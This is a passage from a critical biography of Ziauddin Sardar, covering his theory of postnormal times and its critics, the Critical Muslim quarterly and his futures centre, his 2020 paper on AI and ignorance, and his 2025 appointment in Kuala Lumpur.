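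That paper was by Silvio Funtowicz, an Argentinian mathematician, and Jerome Ravetz, Sardar's mentor from his student days. "Normal science" was Thomas Kuhn's term for solving puzzles within a framework that everyone in a discipline accepts. Funtowicz and Ravetz thought this worked badly when governments needed advice. They sorted problems by how uncertain the facts were and how much depended on the decision. When both are low, applied science is enough. When they are moderate, a client needs professional judgement, such as a surgeon's. Funtowicz and Ravetz called a problem post-normal when either is very high, and wanted an "extended peer community" of affected people to help judge the evidence.

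*Welcome to postnormal times* (Sardar, 2010) uses the example of BSE, the cattle disease that emerged in Britain in the 1980s. Scientific advisers had to weigh the cost of mass slaughter against an unlikely but conceivable danger to people. Cats caught the disease in 1990, and doctors confirmed a human form in 1996, which had killed 164 people in Britain by February 2009. Ministers in 1990 could not have found out by experiment whether to expect a few deaths or a great many, but they still had to decide what people could eat.

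Sardar argued that what Funtowicz and Ravetz had noticed about science was now true of society as a whole. He first made the case in a lecture at City University on 28 October 2009, a year after the banking crash and during the swine flu pandemic. He described an in-between period in which "old orthodoxies are dying, new ones have yet to be born". The wording resembles a famous remark by the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci, whom Sardar did not cite.

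Funtowicz and Ravetz used "post-normal" to describe a kind of problem, so a government could face a post-normal problem with cattle and a normal one with a bridge at the same time. Sardar took a large step from science to society by using the term to describe an age. Critics asked when things had ever been normal. Sardar (2015), in *Postnormal Times Revisited*, answered that "normal" meant whatever is dominant and conventional and what people can predict and control. But his list of normal things also included racism, polluting industries and broken government, which makes "normal" hard to distinguish from what is wrong with the modern world.

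### The three Cs and swine flu

Sardar named three forces that drive postnormal times: complexity, chaos and contradictions. A complex problem has so many connected parts that nobody can solve one of them separately. Sardar drew on the philosopher Paul Cilliers's point that any model of such a system must leave something out, and that the missing part may interact with the rest in ways the modeller cannot foresee. He used chaos to mean that a small event in a network can grow very quickly through positive feedback. In the British fuel protests of September 2000, for example, truckers with mobile phones moved from depot to depot and nearly stopped the country. Contradictions are opposed trends that exist together, such as rapid technical change and a class system that hardly changes.

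Swine flu was his fullest example of complexity. He connected this medical problem to farming, because the outbreak seemed to have started in a Mexican town five miles from a giant pig complex, which existed because shoppers wanted cheap meat. Air travellers carried the virus abroad, and it then became a public education problem too, with television advertisements about sneezing. A government that treated only the patients would not change the rest of the system.

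The other two forces also fit the case. Each infected traveller could infect several more people, and this positive feedback turned a local outbreak into a global one. The contradiction was between knowledge and ignorance. Scientists could sequence a virus faster than ever, and had sequenced SARS in 31 days, but they could not know how this one would mutate until it did. Sardar distinguished this ignorance, which only time can resolve, from confusion caused by too much information and from being unaware of what one does not know.

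Later versions of the theory add four drivers. *Speed* is how quickly a change happens, *scope* is how widely it spreads, *scale* is how deeply it reaches, from institutions down to individual lives, and *simultaneity* is how many such changes happen at once. Swine flu crossed the world in weeks, affected both health ministries and household habits, and coincided with a recession. But the 1918 influenza also spread around the world, even without passenger jets, and coincided with the end of a world war. Without measurements, the four drivers can't distinguish postnormal times from earlier ones, and Sardar mostly gave examples.

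He concluded that people should give up the idea of controlling events, and with it their faith in progress, modernisation and efficiency. Against efficiency he reused the Hajj Research Centre's argument about new roads, and here he correctly credited the general principle to the Victorian economist Jevons. He recommended humility, modesty, accountability and imagination instead, and a discussion that included experts, lay people and children from many cultures.

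A health minister has to order a certain number of vaccine doses by a certain date, and it is not clear how this advice would help, since a humble minister could still order too many or too few. Hoodbhoy had found the same lack of practical guidance in Sardar's list of Islamic concepts. Ringland (2010) tried to provide such guidance in one of the first replies, *Frameworks for coping with post-normal times*, which accepted the diagnosis and offered managers a four-level scale of complexity, scenario planning and a design for organisations that renew themselves. Cubitt, Hassan and Volkmer (2010), in *Postnormal network futures*, took up Sardar's call for imagination by asking what politics would look like if people recognised non-human agents as political actors.

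### Kapoor, Cole and Gary

Sharper criticism came in 2011. NUSAP's web page of abstracts, *Special Issue on Post Normal Science, Futures, March 2011* (2011), lists replies to Sardar alongside papers from an Oxford symposium for Ravetz's eightieth birthday. Sardar answered three of the critics in 2015.

Rakesh Kapoor, writing from New Delhi, thought Sardar had captured the mood of the West after terrorism, recession and climate change. He wrote that the mood in India and most of Asia was confident, and that these countries needed more modernisation and efficiency to save and improve lives. The criticism was awkward for Sardar, who had accused futurists of passing off Western concerns as universal, and the 2010 paper supports it. Its "we" usually means the British, and its examples include the National Health Service, Eton and the railways.

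Sardar replied that the theory was neither Western nor Eastern. He argued that India could not escape global economic shocks or a changing climate, and that the movement of power towards India and China was itself postnormal. But he conceded that postnormality does not affect every place equally, and that a system has to be networked and full of contradictions before it can behave in this way. The theorists' website, Postnormal Times, now carries a similar warning that what is postnormal in one place may be different in another. This is more plausible than the original claim, but it describes some systems rather than an age, which brings the theory back closer to Funtowicz and Ravetz. It also does not answer Kapoor's point about efficiency, because a village without electricity or a clinic would benefit from both, however well connected the rest of the world is.

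Sam Cole made fun of the three Cs. He compared the present with the years after the Black Death, when English poets revived alliterative verse. When people have no empirical connection between their ideas, he suggested, they fall back on triads of similar-sounding words. He wondered whether utopian futures studies had become a substitute for prayer. He also thought humanity had enough knowledge in reserve to solve its problems. Merryl Wyn Davies, Sardar's co-author on other books, answered with an abstract full of words beginning with C. She defended alliteration as an aid to memory and thought, and described Cole's confidence as optimism "of a monumental nature".

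Sardar himself answered that researchers had spent decades gathering evidence for post-normal science. They had, but their evidence concerns fisheries, climate and other areas where science meets policy. It does not show that complexity, chaos and contradictions form a set, or that together they mark a new period of history. His newer evidence was a list of sudden events: the collapse of the Greek economy, the rise of Islamic State, and the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. These are striking, but he chose them after they had happened. He wrote that the theory ought to have some predictive element, and a forecast of which system would turn postnormal next would support it much better than another list.

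Jay Gary was the friendliest of the three. He thought the idea was embryonic and wanted to build it into a theory of historical change using the work of the ecologist C. S. Holling. In Holling's "adaptive cycle", a forest grows, becomes dense and rigid, collapses in a fire or a plague of insects, and reorganises. Holling labelled the collapse omega. Small cycles sit inside larger ones, so a local collapse can sometimes spread upwards. This would give Sardar a mechanism he lacked for explaining why an old order becomes fragile.

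Sardar agreed that the theory needed a more robust framework, but denied that the world had entered an omega phase. He said he had chosen "postnormal" partly to avoid sounding apocalyptic, yet in 2010 he had warned that the next economic crash or pandemic would "spell the end of civilisation as we know it". He also seems to have taken omega to mean the end of everything, whereas in Holling's scheme reorganisation follows it. The passage from omega to reorganisation looks very like an in-between period.

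### The Three Tomorrows and the end of the age

In "The Three Tomorrows of Postnormal Times" (2016), Sardar and the futurist John Sweeney set out a method that divides the future into three parts. The *extended present* contains trends already under way. *Familiar futures* are the ones people recognise from films, novels and forecasts. *Unthought futures* lie outside the thinker's assumptions. The paper later appeared in *The Postnormal Times Reader*, published by the International Institute of Islamic Thought (IIIT), which al-Faruqi had helped to found.

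A passage on cars in the 2010 paper shows how this might work. Replacing petrol engines with electric ones belongs to the extended present, and the flying car is a familiar future. A world without cars is an unthought future, and Sardar complained that the planners rescuing car makers never asked what it would look like. The method is useful because it requires a planning group to continue after listing the trends. It cannot guarantee that the group will notice its own assumptions, so much depends on who takes part. The method has had some use outside futures studies. Portus' *Port Futures in Postnormal Time(s)* draws on it to discuss shipping and supply chains during the Covid-19 pandemic.

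The theorists of postnormal times have changed their minds about how far the age has advanced. In 2010 Sardar announced that the world had entered it. In 2015 he answered yes and no to the question of whether we were there yet, and a year later he and Sweeney called the present "partly postnormal". By 2024 the introduction to IIIT's *The Postnormal Times Reader Volume 2* described postnormal times as "already here", citing evidence that ranged from hurricanes to insects on the menus of smart restaurants.

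In *Postnormal Despite Himself*, an affectionate essay, Serra del Pino (2022), a colleague who calls Sardar his adoptive brother, recalls that the 2010 paper relieved futurists who had failed to foresee the fall of the Berlin Wall and the rise of al-Qaeda. Sardar had told them that their tools had not kept up with a changed reality. The two men disagree about how postnormal times will end. Serra del Pino holds that a transition must finish, even if only in human extinction. Sardar replies that extinction would be "game over" and would make the idea irrelevant.

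In 2021 Sardar described the "transnormal", his name for what he hopes will come next. Serra del Pino noticed that he had moved from describing the world to prescribing how it should be, and doubted that all the prescriptions were compatible. There are two lists of them. One has ten items, each built around a word beginning with "trans". The other has twelve things, all beginning with D, that cultures should assure one another, including definitions, dissent, dignity and destinies.

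## Critical Muslim, the postnormal centre, honours and present roles

In 2009, while still editing *Futures*, Sardar relaunched the Muslim Institute, the London body he had helped to set up in the 1970s. Its first leader, the journalist Kalim Siddiqui, who died in 1996, had championed the Iranian revolution and defended Ayatollah Khomeini's call for the death of the novelist Salman Rushdie. Sardar opposed the call. He remade the institute as a learned society with fellows, and chaired its trust. According to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Professor Ziauddin Sardar*, an older biography, the society promotes "knowledge and thought from a critical Muslim perspective".

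The institute's main publication is *Critical Muslim*, a quarterly it produces with the London publisher Hurst. Each issue is a paperback book of essays on a single theme. The sociologist Tahir Abbas describes the thinking behind this kind of work in *Reading Ziauddin Sardar on "Self" and "Other" in Post-Normal Times* (2022). He writes that Sardar wants critical enquiry from inside Islam, and that the open and changing Islam Sardar has in mind is missing from much of the Muslim world.

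Biographies date the launch of *Critical Muslim* to 2011 or 2012, but 2012 is more likely. The first issue, *The Arabs Are Alive*, is dated January 2012. Sardar's website dates issue 43 to the end of October 2022, which at four issues a year would put the first in the spring of 2012. Sardar may have announced the project in 2011.

Number 43, *Ignorance*, is fairly typical of the magazine. Sardar argues that everyone is ultimately ignorant, and Bruce Lawrence, an American scholar of Islam, engages with Franz Rosenthal's long study of the idea of knowledge in medieval Muslim thought. Ignorance was by then a large part of postnormal theory, so the magazine also let Sardar present his academic interests to general readers.

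It is hard to tell how many people read *Critical Muslim*. Hurst's author page *Ziauddin Sardar*, the Muslim Institute's page and the biography from Sardar's own centre all call the quarterly "influential", but all three organisations have a stake in it and none gives a circulation figure.

### The Centre for Postnormal Policy and Futures Studies

Sardar founded the Centre for Postnormal Policy and Futures Studies (CPPFS) in 2014 to develop the idea of postnormal times. Sources differ on its location. *Ziauddin Sardar*, an undated author note on the Everand book site, places it at East-West University in Chicago, where he had run a similar centre in the 1980s. Sardar gave its address as London in 2020, and Serra del Pino gave Barcelona in 2022. The centre is probably best described as a network of people who write together.

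The network is small. IIIT's second *Postnormal Times Reader* (2024) opens with eleven chapters of overview and method. Sardar, Serra del Pino, Christopher Burr Jones and Liam Mayo wrote or co-wrote nine of them, and Sardar's old mentor Jerome Ravetz wrote another. Any new school of thought starts with a few people who read one another, but Sardar's 1993 complaint about futurists who cite one another could one day apply to his own circle.

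Besides the two readers, the centre has mostly produced methods for groups to think about the future. One is the "polylogue", a conversation among many people with different outlooks, rather than between the two sides of a dialogue. Sardar introduces it in four pages of the second reader, and Mayo and three co-authors follow with a chapter on using it with communities. The first reader, *The Postnormal Times Reader*, covers the theory's origins and applies it to climate change, government, the Middle East and religion. Book lists date it to 2017, though Sardar has cited it as 2019.

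IIIT publishes most of this work, and its *Emerging Epistemologies* (2022) lists the web address of Sardar's centre alongside those of IIIT's own offices. The partnership is surprising, given Sardar's long quarrel with al-Faruqi, who helped found IIIT. It is unclear whether IIIT pays for anything beyond the books.

### "The Smog of Ignorance" and artificial intelligence

Sardar first set out his main argument about AI in a lecture in Kuala Lumpur on 2 November 2019. *The smog of ignorance* (2020), a paper in *Futures*, is based on that lecture. The journal received and accepted it on the same day, 8 April 2020, so an outside referee probably did not read it first. The most advanced language model in the paper is GPT-2, which OpenAI had released in 2019. The paper therefore presents a view of AI from before ChatGPT, which appeared in November 2022.

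He starts from a scheme that the management consultant Russell Ackoff published in 1989. Data becomes information when somebody organises it, information becomes knowledge when somebody explains it, and wisdom is the judgement to use knowledge well. In one of Sardar's medical examples, a heart rate of 50 beats a minute is data. It becomes information once the doctor knows the patient is a child, and written guidelines for treating such children are knowledge. Ackoff thought people could already build computer systems that generate information and knowledge, but that no such system would ever generate wisdom.

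Sardar's complaint is that the scheme leaves out ignorance, which he divides into three kinds:

- *Plain ignorance* includes ordinary lack of knowledge, but also prejudice, lies and manufactured doubt, such as fake climate science.
- *Vincible ignorance* is the kind that effort or time can cure. Nobody yet knows how consciousness works or what genetic engineering will do to society. Sardar also includes distortions that scholars have built into their disciplines, such as Western stereotypes of the East.
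- *Invincible ignorance* covers what people do not know that they do not know, because it lies outside their whole way of seeing the world. More research of the usual sort will not help, since the same assumptions will guide it. People have to question the assumptions.

The boundaries are not very tidy. Islamophobia counts as plain ignorance and Orientalism as vincible ignorance, although Orientalism has often contributed to Islamophobia. Someone who manufactures fake science may also know the truth, and so cause ignorance in others without being ignorant.

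Sardar then traces ignorance up Ackoff's ladder. He compares a page of an old atlas with Google Maps, which tracks its user's location and updates as the user moves. Data now includes people's movements, moods and opinions, and companies collect falsehoods along with facts. When computers search this data for patterns, they find correlations without causes. A government could use such correlations to make migrants look dangerous, and people can mistake a forecast for knowledge even though nobody will know the answer for years. Sardar coined the word "trigoxic" for the mixture of true knowledge, "toxic" knowledge and unexamined assumptions that results at the top of the ladder.

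AI matters in this account because it will increasingly determine what counts as knowledge. Sardar wrote that it would settle "not just how we know but what we know". An AI system learns from existing records, which contain far more of some cultures than of others. If people take their answers from the system, knowledge that is unwritten, or expressed in a form the system cannot use, will gradually stop counting as knowledge. This is very close to his 1993 argument about bibliographies, except that AI does the selecting instead of an editor.

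The mechanism is plausible, but his examples support only part of it. Microsoft's chatbot Tay began producing racist and misogynistic messages within hours of its release in March 2016, and the company shut it down within sixteen hours. Google's photo software labelled Black people as gorillas in 2015. Both cases show that a system can pick up or reproduce prejudice. But users noticed at once and the companies had to act, so neither is a good example of a smog. A bias that users accepted for years because the answers looked normal would support Sardar better.

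He was also careless with some of the technology. He lists GPT-2 among systems whose names come from *Sesame Street*, though it has no connection with the programme. He also quotes, without objection, a 2013 claim that Google could track influenza from search terms about as well as official data. Google's system had badly overestimated the 2012–13 flu season, and the company stopped publishing its estimates in 2015. He could have used this failure as an excellent example of mistaking correlation for knowledge.

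### Why he wanted wisdom to be collective

Sardar thought AI would be "perfectly suitable" for wisdom if wisdom were only expert decision-making, like a fire officer's, but he gave several reasons for thinking it is more than that. One was that psychologists study wisdom by asking people to rate descriptions of wise behaviour, name wise individuals or judge fictional characters. Because the judges are always human, he concluded that wisdom must be a human attribute. This does not follow, since people also judge the safety of bridges and the flavour of cheeses, which are not human attributes.

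He also relied on a 2018 workshop at NordiCHI, a Nordic conference on how people use computers. Participants wrote abstracts for imaginary research papers from the next fifty years, then looked for wisdom in the technologies they had invented. They reported a "gut feeling" that "wisdom is primarily found in humans". These designers' belief is not evidence of what a machine could do.

The argument from responsibility is much better. Sardar took it from the philosopher Shannon Vallor, who holds that a machine cannot answer for its decisions. Suppose a hospital follows a program's advice to withdraw treatment and the patient dies. The family can demand an explanation from the doctor or the hospital's managers, and a court can punish them. Nothing comparable can be done to the program. This argument does not depend on how good the program's advice was, so it has aged better than the rest of the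 paper. It supports keeping a person accountable, but it does not settle whether that person should usually follow the program's advice.

Sardar did not think a wise individual could do the job either, since no one person can know enough. He retold Rumi's story of the men who touch an elephant in the dark and take it for a pillar, a fan or a water spout, depending on which part they reach. They could work out what it was only by combining their reports. He argued that networks of people should likewise pool what they know and decide together, including when to leave something alone.

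Communities also hold what Sardar called tacit knowledge, which people acquire by living and working with others who have it. He thought AI could never have this knowledge, and gave as examples playing the sitar, designing buildings and speaking Urdu. Urdu was a poor example, because chatbots now converse in it, having learned it from text without joining any community. He could still say that they do not know what it is to grow up speaking it.

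A bigger problem is that Sardar wanted wisdom to come from groups that "share common norms, values and goals". By his own account, invincible ignorance comes from assumptions that everybody in a group shares, so such a group would be among the least likely to notice it. The polylogue looks like an attempt to deal with this. In his 2022 essay on the method, Sardar wrote that survival depends on embracing difference, which would require groups whose members do not share all their norms.

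*Critical Muslim* took up the subject in issue 34, *Artificial*, which dates from spring 2020, judging by the magazine's numbering. Sardar has since made his paper the first chapter of *Emerging Epistemologies*, and a shorter edition of that book repeats his call to see through the smog. IIIT reprinted the paper in the second *Postnormal Times Reader* in 2024, more than a year after ChatGPT's release, so he evidently thought it still applied.

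### Honours and public appointments

| Year | Honour or appointment | Body |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2004 | Place among Britain's top 100 public intellectuals | *Prospect* magazine |
| 2006 or 2007 to 2009 | Commissioner | Equality and Human Rights Commission |
| 2009–2010 | Member, Interim National Security Forum | Cabinet Office |
| Probably 2015 | First prize, for *Mecca* | Lahore Literary Festival |
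| Year uncertain | Ramnath Goenka Award for a non-fiction book, for *Mecca* | Ramnath Goenka Foundation, India |
| 2019 | Lifetime achievement award | Association of Muslim Social Scientists |
| 2022 | Issue devoted to his life and work | *World Futures* |

Sardar most likely took office with the first commissioners of the Equality and Human Rights Commission, Britain's statutory equality body, which opened in October 2007. He left in December 2009. Biographies often say he joined in March 2005, but Parliament did not pass the act that created the commission until February 2006. Sardar, who co-wrote *Why Do People Hate America?*, could also comment on British security policy as a member of the National Security Forum, a panel of outside experts that advised ministers. There is no detailed public record of what he told either body.

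The Lahore prize was more likely awarded in February 2015 than in 2014, the year usually given, because the festival takes place in February and Bloomsbury published *Mecca* in autumn 2014. *Prospect*'s list is more than twenty years old, but organisers still use it to introduce him, as in *Ziauddin Sardar in Conversation with Shadaab Rahemtulla*, the University of Edinburgh's notice for a November 2024 event.

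The *World Futures* issue is the most substantial of these tributes, and friends such as Serra del Pino wrote much of it. Iftikhar Malik, who had known Sardar for three decades, covers his books and his work as an organiser in the essay *Ziauddin Sardar* and places him "in the vanguard of a new and dynamic Muslim scholarship". In May 2025 Abbas's essay reappeared in a book of tributes, *Celebrating a Life Beyond "Normal"*, edited by Christopher Jones, one of the main authors at Sardar's own centre. These writers know his work very well, but Hoodbhoy and Kapoor are more useful on its weaknesses.

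### Back to Kuala Lumpur

Sardar returned to Malaysia, where he had advised Anwar Ibrahim decades earlier, for his newest post. On 5 February 2025 Anwar, now prime minister, launched the International Institute of Futures Studies (IIFS) at the International Islamic University Malaysia (IIUM). Bernama's *PM Anwar Launches IIFS, Aims To Elevate IIUM As Global Leader* (2025) describes the IIFS as an institute for research on the future of the Islamic world, with the aim of becoming a leading centre of reference on Islamic thought, philosophy and global development.

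At the same ceremony, Anwar launched a collection of writings by the Algerian thinker Malik Bennabi. Islamonweb's *A Launch for the Ages*, by the IIUM lecturer Mohamed Aslam Akbar Hasani, explains Bennabi's idea of "colonizability", an outlook that leaves a society open to foreign domination even after the colonial power has left. Sardar's essay on colonising the future had mostly blamed Western futurists, while Bennabi asked why other societies were so ready to accept foreign priorities.

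Neither Bernama nor Hasani mentions Sardar. The Muslim Institute's page *Ziauddin Sardar* names him as director of IIFS, and his appointment is usually dated to 2025. He is a trustee of the Muslim Institute, so its page is close to his own statement. There is no particular reason to doubt it, but a university announcement would be better evidence and would also show whether he was in charge from the start.

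The launch offers some evidence of his influence on Anwar, which was hard to find in the 1990s. Anwar said that futures studies had already shaped two of his policy frameworks, Malaysia MADANI (his government's programme) and SCRIPT (an acronym for a list of values from sustainability to trust). He credited the field, not Sardar personally. But Anwar's own 2025 book, published by Hurst and discussed in New Mandala's *Book review*, is subtitled *Justice, Reform and Ignorance in Postnormal Times*. The subtitle plainly shows that Anwar has been reading Sardar, but not whether his ministries plan any differently as a result.

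Hurst published Sardar's memoir, *Three Begums: The Women Who Shaped My Life*, in 2025. In 2026 IIIT and CPPFS published *An Introduction to Islamic Futures*, which he wrote with Mirza Sarajkic, and The Jakarta Post reported that Anwar launched it that April. Sardar and Sarajkic (2026) argue that Muslims have a long and largely forgotten tradition of studying the future systematically. They look for it in the Qur'an, the sayings of the Prophet, and classical authors such as al-Farabi, al-Maqrizi and ibn Khaldun. Lists of Sardar's books also include a general *Introduction to Future Studies* from the same year.

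Ibn Khaldun, who wrote in the fourteenth century about why dynasties rise and decay, is a good candidate for such a tradition. Citing scripture is riskier for Sardar, because he had ridiculed writers for finding modern physics in the Qur'an. He can reasonably answer that a sacred text may teach people to take responsibility for later generations without containing hidden science. The claim that the tradition was "objective and systematic" is harder to defend, because it requires showing that the classical writers had methods for studying the future as well as a concern for it.

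He also still travels to speak. On 25 November 2024 he lectured on foresight in Rabat at ICESCO, the Islamic world's counterpart to UNESCO. Students and researchers could also attend a workshop on thinking about the future (ICESCO, 2024). Academia Magazine's *UMT Hosts 7th Khurram Murad Memorial Lecture* reports his talk on the crises of Muslim societies at the University of Management and Technology in Pakistan. The lecture commemorates Khurram Murad, a leader of Jamaat-e-Islami, Pakistan's main Islamist party.

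Sardar no longer chairs the Muslim Institute but remains a trustee. He edits *Critical Muslim* and directs both CPPFS and the institute in Kuala Lumpur. His centre's biography also lists him as a consulting editor of *Futures*.
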